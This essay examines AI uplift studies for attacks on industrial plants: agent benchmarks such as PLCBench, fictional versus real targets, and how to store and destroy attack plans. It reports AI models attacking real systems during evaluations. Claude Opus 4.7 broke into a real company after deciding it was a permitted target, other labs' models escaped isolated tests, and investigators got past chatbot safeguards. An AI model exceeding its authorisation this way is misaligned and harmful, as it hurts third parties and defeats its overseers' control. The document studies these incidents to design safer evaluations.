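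A model with one try at each of eight objectives, and a 70 per cent chance of success every time, would get a perfect score about once in 17 tests, so a perfect score is not conclusive. Booz Allen also chose the objectives, and moving a robotic arm is very different from wrecking a factory. PLCBench had a stricter definition of success, but its agents started with access to the controller. Zhou and colleagues did not test damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or how human operators would respond. Nobody appears to have published a test that covers the whole path from the edge of the network to lasting damage.

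Simulated plants have a clear advantage over written attack plans because defenders can use them too. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, where researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers do.

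Studies like PLCBench are not necessarily safer than studies that collect attack plans from participants. A successful PLCBench run leaves a record of commands that worked on a real commercial controller, whereas an expert reading a participant's plan can only estimate whether it would work. The record could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the plan, so the ranking by hazard is only rough. Zhou and colleagues decided to withhold the successful command sequences and the full records of attacks on the physical controllers. They planned to release the simulations, scoring rules and edited prompts, but acknowledged that these could also save someone effort in assembling an attack experiment.

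### Why test people at all?

Neither Booz Allen nor Zhou and colleagues tested what a novice could do with the models. In both studies, researchers built the set-up, stated the objective clearly and connected the agent to its target. A novice would have to do this alone, get past refusals and notice when the model was wrong. In the Amazon study, the instructions were good but the plans were poor, which suggests that these difficulties are real.

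Paskov and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They write that most evaluations compare AI systems with each other, and that benchmarks alone poorly predict what happens when people use the systems.

Developers' own rules also refer to human uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold from one framework, which a model would cross if it gave non-experts "material uplift" towards producing and deploying a CBRN weapon. According to that framework, uplift studies can measure this, but the review found that the framework did not define "material". One possible definition is the minimum difference in scores that Gupta and colleagues later required.

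Amazon has used such studies in release decisions. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) combined benchmarks, expert testing and uplift studies to decide whether the Nova Premier model exceeded Amazon's release thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar combination of methods for CBRN weapons. Strictly speaking, a developer cannot tell from an agent's score whether its model has crossed such a threshold.

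That argument is weaker than it seems, because developers write their own thresholds. A company could decide that a model also meets the threshold if it can carry out the attack by itself. A better reason for human trials is that it is hard to predict what novices will do, and rewording a threshold wouldn't make it easier.

Experts could instead estimate the uplift, which would produce no attack plans. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) did this for several kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts. It then calculated how much AI would add to expected annual losses. In a scenario about large infrastructure, the estimators consistently wrote that current AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. That may have been right in late 2025, but it was badly out of date after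 the Booz Allen test. Estimates can be revised quickly, but their accuracy depends on the estimators knowing what people can do with the latest models, which is what a trial is meant to find out.

### The case against a human trial

If an agent can carry out an attack by itself and anyone can use it, a novice needs only to start it. In that case, the developer already has enough reason to add safeguards, and a human trial would mainly produce a collection of attack plans. RAND's work on general hacking supports this view, since the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested completed the harder attack chains that nearly everyone with a chatbot had failed to complete.

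Human trials are also slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that obtaining ethical review, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. According to the same paper, recruiting a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible. This problem would be severe in a plant study, because a paid volunteer with two days to work is a poor substitute for a motivated attacker with months.

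Governments can also get persuasive evidence without a trial. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked four popular AI platforms for help with attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that they obtained plans they judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. Two were for physical attacks on the electrical grid. GAO found that the information was not new, but that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

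The comparison with weeks or months is a claim about uplift, but the published summary describes no comparison group that could support it. Measuring how much time AI saves would require better evidence, but deciding whether the platforms' safeguards need work probably would not, because the investigators got past the safeguards on all four.

The most damaging objection is that developers may ignore a trial that finds no uplift. They could say, often with good reason, that the participants had too little time, that the model has since improved or that a real attacker would try harder. But if neither a positive nor a null result would change what the developer plans to do, the trial fails the first condition of the necessity test.

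### What a null result could change

Supporters of human trials can reply that safeguards have costs. A filter that blocks detailed questions about industrial controllers will also block a plant engineer who is trying to diagnose a fault. If novices gain nothing from the answers, the filter makes the engineer's work harder without making any plant safer. Some decisions could therefore turn on a null result:

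| Decision | Could a null result change it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot should refuse detailed OT questions from ordinary users | Yes. The developer could answer them and concentrate on monitoring agents. |
| Whether to relax an existing safeguard | Yes, but only if participants used the model without that safeguard. Otherwise the null result may simply mean that the safeguard works. |
| Whether to restrict agents that can act on networks | Not if participants used only a chatbot. Tests of the agents are more relevant. |
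| Whether to publish a model's weights | Rarely. The developer cannot take them back, and better tools could later make the same model more capable. |
| Whether plants should improve their defences | No. Attackers are already probing industrial controllers. |

How much a null result should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before and how good the trial was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a safeguard is justified if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the model gives substantial uplift. A trial would detect such uplift 80 per cent of the time, and would falsely indicate it 5 per cent of the time when there was none.

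If the developer starts out thinking that the chance of uplift is 50 per cent, the chance that it remains after a null result is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17 per cent

This is below 20 per cent, so the developer would drop the safeguard. But if the developer starts at 90 per cent, perhaps because agents have done very well in simulated plants, the result is different:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 65 per cent

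The developer would keep the safeguard whatever the trial found, so there would be no point in running it for this decision.

A weak trial has the same problem. If it would detect real uplift only half the time, a developer who started with a 50 per cent estimate that the uplift is real would still put it at 34 per cent after a null result, which is too high to drop the safeguard. Trials can easily be this weak. RAND called its evidence of greater uplift for novices limited, despite the large gap on its easiest chain.

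### Testing novices without written plans

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a human trial has to collect attack plans. Researchers could instead ask novices to attack a simulated plant, with either an AI agent or only a search engine, and use software to record the effects on the process. RAND's trial already used practical challenges for general hacking, and PLCBench's scoring would work whether a person or a model gave the commands.

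Such a trial would measure what novices can do with AI, which tests of agents alone do not measure. It would need no graders, so no expert comments would correct the participants' mistakes. The session records and the participants' memories would still be hazards. If almost nobody in the search-engine group succeeded, which seems likely for complete novices, the AI group's success rate would nearly equal the uplift.

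Written plans would still let experts judge consequences that a simple simulation leaves out, such as whether equipment would break or whether operators would notice in time. A better simulation could cover some of these consequences, but building one takes money and engineering knowledge. Researchers who want full plans should therefore be able to name the consequence that matters to the decision and explain why they cannot simulate it.

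### When each side is right

Opponents of a human trial are right when a publicly available agent can cause physical harm from an ordinary starting point, using instructions a novice could write. They are also right when the developer has already decided to add the safeguards, or when the model will be obsolete before the results arrive.

Supporters of a trial in which novices write attack plans are right when tests of AI agents cannot show how much a novice would gain, because the agents mostly fail on their own or succeed only after specialists have set them up. The developer must also have committed to deciding differently if the trial finds no uplift, and the trial must be large enough to make that finding credible. Even then, written plans are justified only if a trial with novices in a simulated plant could not answer the question.

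The 2026 evidence favours the opponents on whether to put safeguards on agents, because GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79 per cent of its PLCBench runs and Booz Allen's models met every objective. It is less clear whether chatbots should refuse detailed questions about operational technology, since specialists prepared both tests and neither included a novice. A human trial could help settle this, but it should start with a simulated plant.

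## Real, disguised and fictional plants

Researchers have to choose a plant whether participants write attack plans or attack a simulation. The choice affects how much the result reveals about real attacks and who could be hurt if the materials leaked. Inventing a plant is a weaker precaution than one might expect, even though nobody can attack a factory that does not exist. In 2026, an invented target led AI models to attack a real company.

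### Five kinds of target

- A named real plant is a working site that the dossier identifies.
- A disguised real plant is a working site whose name and location the researchers have removed.
- A composite plant combines features of several real facilities.
- A research plant is a published model or testbed that engineers already use for experiments. The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of a chemical plant, which engineers at the American company Eastman published in 1993. SWaT is a small working water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research.
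- An invented plant is one that engineers design from scratch for the study.

| Target | Realism | Hazard if the plans leak | Owner's consent | Re-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named real plant | Highest | Highest, because a thief knows where to use them | Essential | Already identified |
| Disguised real plant | Almost as high | Almost as high once somebody recognises the site | Essential, because the disguise may fail | Often easy for people in the industry |
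| Composite plant | High if the parts fit together | Moderate to high | Needed from every owner who supplied non-public information | Harder, but one unusual part can reveal its source |
| Research plant | Usually simpler than a working plant | Lower, but parts of a plan may work elsewhere | None for a published model; the operator's for a physical testbed | Already public, and nobody depends on it |
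| Invented plant | Depends on the designers | Low to high, depending on how closely it resembles real plants | None | It may match a real plant by chance |

A disguised real plant is usually the worst choice, because researchers may believe they have protected the owner when they have not. Suppose a country has 2,000 mid-sized water plants and the dossier gives five unremarkable facts about one of them. Half the plants share the first fact, a fifth share the second, a quarter the third, a fifth the fourth and a tenth the fifth. If the facts are unrelated, only one plant fits them all:

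2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

Removing more detail works well in other kinds of research. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of AI in critical infrastructure, describes removing or generalising sensitive details so that readers could not identify the participants. Readers can understand an engineer's views on AI without knowing the layout of the engineer's plant, but graders need the details that identify a plant to judge an attack plan written for it.

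In a composite plant, equipment taken from one site may not suit a process taken from another. Participants may then find a weakness that exists only because of this mismatch, and graders would have to decide whether to reward a clever attack that relies on a design mistake.

Research plants avoid most questions of consent and make it easier to compare studies. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of standard tasks, partly because organisations could split the cost. But engineers have written about the Tennessee Eastman process for more than thirty years, and some of that work concerns attacks on it. A model trained on these papers may produce a good plan from memory but do much worse on an ordinary plant. The process is also only partly fictional, because Eastman's engineers based it on a real one and changed the details to protect the company's secrets.

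### Whether a fictional plant makes the plans harmless

The argument that using a fictional plant removes the information hazard can start from Bostrom's definition of such hazards, which covers only true information. A plan to attack an invented factory is not true of any real one, because the factory's buildings do not exist and its network addresses lead nowhere. A thief would have to find a suitable target before using the plan.

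Much of an attack plan explains how a plant with a certain process and equipment would fail, and that explanation can be correct even if no such plant exists. Expert graders have never worked at the invented plant, so they judge the plan by what they know about real ones. If nothing in the plan applied to real plants, they would have no basis for scoring it.

A simulation could score attacks without experts, so researchers could in principle give it physics unlike any real plant's. But the model's knowledge of real plants would then be useless to participants, and the study would no longer measure the danger it was meant to.

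How far a leaked plan could be reused depends on how closely other plants resemble the one it describes. Real plants resemble each other because operators buy controllers from the same few vendors, engineering firms reuse standard designs, and operators who must meet the same regulations often choose similar equipment. A competent engineer who invents a typical plant will therefore describe many real ones without meaning to.

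The number of matching plants can be estimated roughly. Suppose an attack plan depends on three features of an invented water plant. Of the country's 2,000 mid-sized plants, 30 per cent have the same process design, 25 per cent have the same family of controllers and 50 per cent have similar operating procedures. If the features are unrelated, the number of plants with all three is:

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 75

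The features are probably related, because a firm that builds several plants tends to give them the same design and controllers. The number of matching plants could range from zero, if the features never occur together, to 500, if they overlap as much as possible. An engineer who knows the industry can narrow this range, but the researchers cannot assume that no plants match.

An attack plan for one of those 75 real plants would also apply to the other 74. Replacing that plant with a realistic fictional one removes the direct threat to it but leaves the risk to the others roughly unchanged.

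Differences between sites still provide some protection, but AI agents could weaken it by working out those differences themselves. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested sometimes worked out which controller data corresponded to which part of the process without being told. However, those agents already had access to the controller, which a thief with a stolen plan would not have.

Using an invented plant reduces the hazard, because someone who steals the plan gets no address, site map or list of what a particular operator has installed. RAND found this kind of information to be scarce in 2004. But researchers should store a good plan for a realistic invented plant as if it described a real one, because it may fit dozens of real plants.

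### How much realism the study needs

Researchers could make the plans safer by making the plant less realistic, but the study might then be worthless. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone, identified only as Expert N, who had this worry about a cybersecurity study. N wondered whether the lab environments were close enough to real ones and said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

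N has a point, because a developer should not relax a safeguard based on an exercise that no real attacker would face. But researchers can invent the plant's name, town and staff with almost no loss to the study, as long as they keep its engineering realistic. The process and equipment matter much more because a model's knowledge of them might help a novice.

The plant's engineering needs to be realistic only where it affects the comparison. If the dossier gives both groups a complete equipment list, the study cannot measure whether AI would have helped them find one. That may be acceptable if the developer wants to know whether novices can plan an attack once they have the information, but it would be misleading if the question is whether they could attack a plant starting from nothing.

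The error can go in either direction. The study may hide the uplift if the plant is so simple that the search-engine group does well without the model, or if the equipment is so obscure that the model provides little useful information about it. The study could exaggerate the uplift if the plant closely resembles published examples that the model's answers draw on but the search-engine group fails to find.

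Using one realistic plant also limits what a study can show. Another interviewee, Expert A, told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the routes to harm in order to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. Finding no uplift at an invented waterworks would be weak evidence that there is none at a refinery, even if engineers had designed the waterworks carefully.

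Expert A also suggested that, before a study starts, researchers ask specialists and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real problem. For a plant study, the researchers could show the developer a short description of the proposed plant and ask whether a null result there would change its decision. If the developer says the plant is too artificial, the researchers will know before anyone writes an attack plan.

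### The fictional company with a real website

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built an exercise in which a model played a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company. The model had to break into the company's simulated systems and retrieve a piece of information. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name does not belong to a real company or website, but according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the check missed a little-known domain with the same name.

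Anthropic used the exercise to test Claude, and told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete the task against the simulated company, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

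Nobody noticed until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its old test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. Four were the runs against the company attacked because of its name, and the other two affected two other organisations.

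The same name misled other models. OpenAI (2026) reported that, during an Irregular test, one of its models mistook a real website for the fictional target and attacked it. Semafor reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

Anthropic first said that Claude had mistaken the real company for part of the simulation, but corrected this in September after a closer analysis. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the company was real, but had assumed it was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it and its name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. When researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given permission,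 it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with small changes. In the unmodified version, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business lowered this only to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. When the operator directly told the model that access was prohibited, the rate fell to zero.

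These replays suggest that a fictional plant needs an explicit boundary as well as a safe name. Irregular had given the models the simulated company's internal addresses, but Anthropic found that none of Irregular's prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet access. A model given only the claim has no instruction to follow if the claim turns out to be false.

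Anthropic also asks testers to isolate their systems by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. A short pilot would be a poor substitute for these precautions. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at exactly one in 10,000, a pilot of 100 runs would miss the problem 99 per cent of the time.

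Searching for incidents afterwards is not reliable either. The July review missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

A plant study with human participants cannot copy all these precautions, because the comparison group needs a search engine. A participant who searches for the fictional waterworks and finds a real one may, in good faith, copy its details into the attack plan. The plan would then describe a real plant, which the researchers were trying to avoid by using a fictional one. Researchers can give participants web access on one computer and the simulated plant on another, unconnected computer. Participants also need a clear rule against researching or contacting any real operator.

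### Turning a mid-sized water plant into a study target

Suppose researchers want to study a water plant that serves about 80,000 people. They first decide what the attacker is trying to achieve. Gupta and colleagues required every scenario in their weapons study to aim for at least 100 casualties. The water researchers instead choose a week without running water, because the best plans would then be less dangerous. They accept that they will learn less about attacks meant to kill people.

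Two water engineers design a fictional plant from textbooks and general experience, without using documents from any real site. They include only the information that participants need to plan attacks and graders need to judge the plans. A staff directory and photographs would make the dossier more convincing without making the scores more accurate.

The researchers then check the name against company registers, lists of water utilities, maps and registered web domains. They also look for similar spellings, because one model in Irregular's tests moved on to a site whose name was only somewhat like the fictional one. Web addresses in the dossier end in ".example", which internet standards reserve for documentation so that nobody can register a real site there. The researchers repeat the name searches before every session, since a company could adopt the name after the study is designed.

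An outside engineer who had no part in the design now tries to identify the plant. She gets the dossier, a search engine, an AI model and a day to work. She lists the five real plants it most resembles and gives a probability for each. Her answer matters even though the plant is invented, because a thief who read the same dossier might pick the same real plant she did.

Suppose an engineer reads the dossier on an invented plant and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it describes one particular real plant, because of an unusual layout. The designers change the layout and send the new version to a different engineer, since the first already has a plant in mind. He gives no real plant more than a 5 per cent chance of being the one described. The researchers also give him a disguised description of a real plant, whose operator has published its details and agreed to the exercise, to check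 whether he can recognise it. If he can't, his failure to match the invented plant to a real one is only weak evidence that it doesn't resemble one.

One tester is not enough if recognition depends on where people have worked. If one in five engineers in the industry would recognise the plant, a single tester would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and five testers would all miss it 33 per cent of the time. But each tester is another person who has read the dossier, so the researchers should stop adding them when any remaining doubt about recognition no longer affects the design.

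A consultant who has worked at many water plants then judges transferability. The consultant lists the features that a successful plan would probably depend on and estimates how many real plants share them. Suppose the answer is the 75 plants calculated earlier. The designers could replace the common controllers with a type found at only 5 per cent of plants, which would reduce the number of matches to 15:

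2,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 15

Using rare controllers in the dossier makes the plan less transferable, but the model may know less about them, so the study could underestimate the uplift at ordinary plants. Rare equipment also makes the 15 plants that do match easier to find. The designers therefore can't judge the change by the transferability figure alone, and they have to repeat the re-identification test on the altered dossier.

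After the study, the consultant should read the few highest-scoring plans, because participants may have relied on features nobody expected. A plan that needs only one common feature could work at hundreds of real plants, even if the invented plant as a whole resembles none of them.

### Planting a deliberate impossibility

Instead of rare controllers, the designers could use a device that no manufacturer makes and give it a role in every successful attack. Anyone who stole the plan and tried it in a real plant would then fail at that step. Whether this is a good solution depends largely on whether the researchers tell anyone that the device is fictional.

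If they keep it secret, they may spoil the comparison. Suppose that without the impossible device, the average score would be 6 out of 10 with AI and 4 without it. The model warns 40 per cent of its users that the device could not exist, while only 10 per cent of the other group notice. Everyone who notices abandons a sound plan and loses 4 points. The averages become:

- With AI: 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4
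- Without AI: 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.6

The difference falls from 2 points to 0.8, below the minimum of about one point that Gupta and colleagues required for material uplift. The study would report no material uplift because the model had given good advice. An expert grader who spots the impossibility may also mark down every plan that depends on it, while a less attentive colleague gives the same plans high scores.

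Telling everyone about the device removes most of these problems. The dossier explains how it behaves, and participants, graders and the model all treat it as real. The exercise then has a solution only within the fiction. But an experienced thief can see which step needs replacing and may be able to ask an AI model for a substitute. The device gives the most protection when it replaces the hardest engineering knowledge, but that is also the knowledge the study is trying to test.

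Tests of AI agents need particular care, because an agent that cannot complete its task may look for another way to do so. Three of the four incidents that Anthropic analysed began after a model failed to beat or reach its assigned target. In one, the target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In another, the model accidentally made the target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the set-up kept it running. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that every task can be solved in principle.

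Allowing the agent to give up also helps. When researchers replayed the case of the 24-hour shutdown and told the model that it could stop without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. An openly fictional device is therefore reasonable if the simulated attack remains solvable and the agent can stop. Concealing that a task is impossible distorts the scores in studies with people, and it is worse with agents because they may go looking for a real plant.

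## Storing, sharing and destroying the plans

Researchers have to protect the plans whatever kind of target they chose. By the end of a study, copies of a single plan may be on a participant's laptop, in an online workspace, on a grading platform and in several backups, each managed by different people.

### From the first keystroke to the audit copy

Copies of the plan accumulate while the participant is still writing it. Many online editors save the text every few seconds and keep the old versions, so a sentence that the participant deletes may survive in the document's history. Gupta and colleagues used a shared online workspace, with one facilitator for every 5 to 15 participants. In such a workspace, the participant, the facilitator and the administrators can all read the plan. Researchers can restrict access by lending participants laptops that cannot print or copy to removable drives,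 giving each participant access to only one document, and switching off the version history.

The conversations with the AI model contain much of the same material as the plans. Participants in the Amazon study wrote 353 plans with the model's help and held 6,829 conversations with it, or about 19 for each plan. Amazon was testing its own model, so it did not need to send the conversations to another company. Most outside researchers would use somebody else's model, and the provider's staff might read the logs, especially if a misuse filter flags them. Before the study starts, the provider should agree in writing how long it will keep the logs and who may read them, and should commit not to train on them, because a later model could otherwise learn the plans. Researchers could avoid the provider by running a downloadable model on their own computers, but they would then be testing a different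 model. The search company also records what participants in the search-engine group look up.

More people see the plans during grading than at any other stage. Amazon's 67 experts graded plans at least 2,800 times, or about 42 times each, so one careless expert could have leaked about 40 plans. A grading platform should show experts only the plans they have to score, record each time someone opens one, and close an expert's account when the work is done. It can also block downloads, although it can't stop anyone from photographing the screen.

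Researchers could avoid showing most graders a whole plan. Amazon told its experts to score each phase of an attack as if the earlier phases had succeeded, so in principle a different expert could score each phase. Only someone estimating whether the whole attack would work would need to read the full plan. Dividing the grading this way would take more experts, and some might misjudge a phase without seeing what led up to it.

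The statisticians can do most of their work without reading any plans, using only each plan's scores, its author's group and a random code in place of its title. Somebody else should keep the list that connects the codes to the plans, because in the earlier invented example a thief who had both the plans and the scores could do 15 times as much expected harm as one who had only the plans. Some analysis requires the text. For example, Gupta and colleagues searched the conversations for words typical of technical instructions. Researchers can run such a search on the computer that holds the conversations and export only the counts.

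Backups are easy to forget because software makes them automatically. The organisation's IT staff can usually read them, and so can an outside storage company if it holds the encryption keys. Researchers should encrypt the plans before any backup system copies them. If they need a copy for later audit, they should keep only one, encrypted so that it takes two named people to open it.

Gupta and colleagues describe how plans moved from the workspace through two rounds of quality checks to the grading platform. They do not say whether Amazon encrypted the plans, how long it kept them or whether it has destroyed them. Amazon may well have had strict rules that it chose not to publish, but then the next team cannot learn from them and the people whom a leak might harm cannot judge whether they were adequate.

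An ordinary data protection plan would only partly fill this gap. RAND's *Data Safeguarding Plan*, written in 2022 for a study of support for military personnel who report harassment, limits the files to authorised staff and requires encrypted disks and restricted folders. A plant study needs these measures too, but RAND was protecting the people it interviewed, and it set no date for destroying its research notes. Removing names, which makes interview notes much less dangerous, does almost nothing to make an attack plan safer.

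### Erasing the copies

Deleting a file often removes only the entry that tells the computer where to find it. The usual American guide to doing this properly is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, wrote the current edition, which replaced one from 2014 in September 2025. In the draft they released for comment that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain three methods:

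- Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. It defeats someone who plugs in the drive and looks for old files, but it can miss parts of flash memory that ordinary commands do not reach.
- Purging makes the data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory, and usually leaves the device fit for reuse. It may use special commands built into the drive.
- Destroying makes the data unrecoverable and the device useless, for instance by melting or burning it.

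Storage devices that held attack plans need to be purged or destroyed, because a foreign intelligence service could afford the laboratory work to recover data erased by simpler methods. Paper copies have to be destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on repeated overwriting, which was once common practice, and say that putting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. They recommend shredding storage devices only for the least sensitive data. They also prefer erasing a whole device to erasing selected files, which is a good reason to give a plant study its own computers.

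Researchers cannot melt a cloud company's servers. For cloud storage, the only workable option may be cryptographic erase, which means destroying the encryption key and leaving the scrambled data where it is. It also solves most of the problem with backups:

1. Before the study, the researchers create an encryption key and store it away from the systems that will hold the plans.
2. The participant's computer encrypts each plan before saving it anywhere.
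3. Every stored copy, including any backup that nobody remembers, is unreadable without the key.
4. When the study ends, the researchers erase every copy of the key.
5. Scrambled plans may sit in old backups for years, but nobody can read them.

The fourth step, destroying the encryption key, can take less than a second. But it fails if somebody saved a draft before encryption was switched on, or if a backup system copied the key along with the plans. A cloud company that manages its customers' keys might also keep a copy. The final edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) explains when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable, according to a summary of the changes. Researchers who do not know where all the keys are should assume that they cannot erase the plans this way.

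### The substation study

In early 2013, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the reliability of the American power grid, asked his staff to identify the country's most critical substations and simulate their failure. One senior official wrote that the result would be "a very nice road map" for somebody planning attacks.

The staff did not expect anyone outside FERC to see the study. But the chairman wanted utilities to improve their security, and he mentioned the findings to industry officials on the day he first heard them. A senior official suggested showing outsiders generic simulations instead, but the chairman refused. From June to October 2013, he and his staff briefed people from industry, federal agencies and Congress.

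The findings reached the press early in 2014. Fox News recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that a coordinated attack on a few key substations could cause blackouts across the country. The chairman, who had left office by then, denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the general weaknesses with at least one journalist.

FERC's controls were "severely lacking", according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). The investigators found several problems:

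- Staff labelled different versions of the study differently and did not always lock them away.
- A personal laptop and a portable device containing parts of the study left the building without approval.
- FERC produced 106 signed nondisclosure agreements, but some officials and congressional staff had seen the study without signing one.
- The former chairman said that outsiders had only viewed the presentation, while some Department of Energy officials said they had received copies.
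- FERC did not seek a formal decision on whether the study was classified for about a year after a staff member first raised the question.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information*, an urgent alert issued in April 2014, raised the possibility that copies of the material remained on servers, desktop computers, laptops, portable devices and copiers, some of them belonging to former employees. It recommended taking every affected system out of service. FERC's employees had to search their own files and log what they found, and a team moved the material to a locked room.

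According to the same alert, at least one presentation should have been classified from the start. But in August 2014 the Department of Energy decided that the study was not classified, partly because its scenarios depended on several very unlikely failures happening together. The leak may therefore have done less harm than people feared. FERC was lucky, because the copies went out before anyone had settled whether the study was classified.

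The former chairman understandably thought that the study was unclassified because it came from public sources, and that utilities could not fix a weakness they had never heard of. Federal experts later argued against classifying it because they could not then have shared it with industry. But the utilities needed to know about their own substations, not to see a map of the most critical ones in the country. Researchers studying a plant should decide who may see the plans, and which parts, before anyone writes them.

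### The wrong Aurora

In May 2014, the journalist Scott Ainslie asked the Department of Homeland Security for its files on Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. His request, *Operation Aurora* (2014), is on MuckRock, a website where people file public records requests and share the replies. In early July, the department sent him more than 800 pages about a different Aurora. According to Threatpost, they concerned a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory in which engineers destroyed a generator with a cyberattack.

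SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* reports that many of the released pages were old weekly reports and that the Department of Homeland Security had blacked out others. But some of the remaining pages gave examples of facilities that might be vulnerable.

The department replied that it had released the documents before and had reviewed them thoroughly for sensitive information. Joe Weiss, a specialist in the security of industrial controls, rejected this in Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* (2014) and called several of the pages a hit list. NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013) gives some support to the department's claim of an earlier release. It lists Aurora papers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released in March 2013, after Homeland Security referred a request to it. The list does not show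 whether the disputed pages were among the papers released then.

Perry Pederson, who ran the department's control systems programme at the time of the test, thought the files did not explain the underlying engineering very clearly. If he was right, they were mainly an attention hazard, since they could draw an attacker's attention to certain facilities without explaining the hardest part of the attack.

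A plant study could easily repeat the mistake, because if an agency holds a copy of the plans, officials who had nothing to do with the study may have to decide years later whether to release them. A distinctive project name would help them find the right file, and a warning on every page would help them recognise the plans. It would be safer still to give the agency only the information it needs to act on, so that it could not release the rest by accident.

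### Whether the law protects a researcher's plan

United States law restricts the release of several categories of sensitive but unclassified information about infrastructure. An attack plan for a waterworks usually does not belong to any of them if it stays with a private research team.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is the broadest of these protections. The Department of Homeland Security (2022) describes its rules as covering information that the public voluntarily gives to the federal government. The definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also requires the information to concern the security of critical infrastructure and be "not customarily in the public domain". A researcher could therefore seek this protection by submitting a plan to the government, but a plan for an invented plant, assembled from public facts, might not qualify. A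 plan for a real factory might not qualify either, because critical infrastructure must be so vital that its loss would have a debilitating effect on the country.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) protects some sensitive information as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) limits the electric part of this category to unclassified information that a federal agency has produced or received and that FERC or the Secretary of Energy has designated. A plan to attack a power station might qualify once an agency had it, but a plan to attack a food factory would not. Anyone submitting information to FERC as CEII must also justify the designation and separate out whatever is public, which would be difficult for an attack plan assembled entirely from public facts.

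Even FERC's own study fit the CEII category poorly. FERC officials told the Inspector General's investigators that they had created the category to protect documents received from industry. In 2016, FERC changed its procedures to carry out a new law, and they now also cover information the commission generates. The change does not affect a plan stored on a private researcher's laptop.

Nuclear Safeguards Information, by contrast, can include plans that never reach the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it covers details of how licensed nuclear sites protect their materials and equipment, and anyone who produces or acquires such details must protect them. A researcher's plan could therefore qualify if it set out a real site's security measures. A plan for an invented nuclear plant probably would not, but researchers should ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before they start.

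For most plants, researchers have to rely on contracts to keep attack plans confidential. The Inspector General's investigators found that people who had left federal service, or never belonged to it, apparently faced no penalty for disclosing sensitive unclassified information. A contract can impose one, but suing a former participant cannot make the plan secret again. Researchers at public universities should also check whether state records laws would let someone request the plans. Submitting the plans to a federal agency may protect them legally, but it creates another copy that the agency must keep secure.

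### The case for keeping them

Destroying each plan as soon as the experts have graded it would best protect secrecy, but universities, funders and journals often require researchers to keep their data for years. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that US agencies may destroy federal records only by following procedures set in law. A team should work out which of these rules apply before recruiting anyone, because it cannot honestly promise a plant's owner that it will destroy the plans if its funder can demand a copy.

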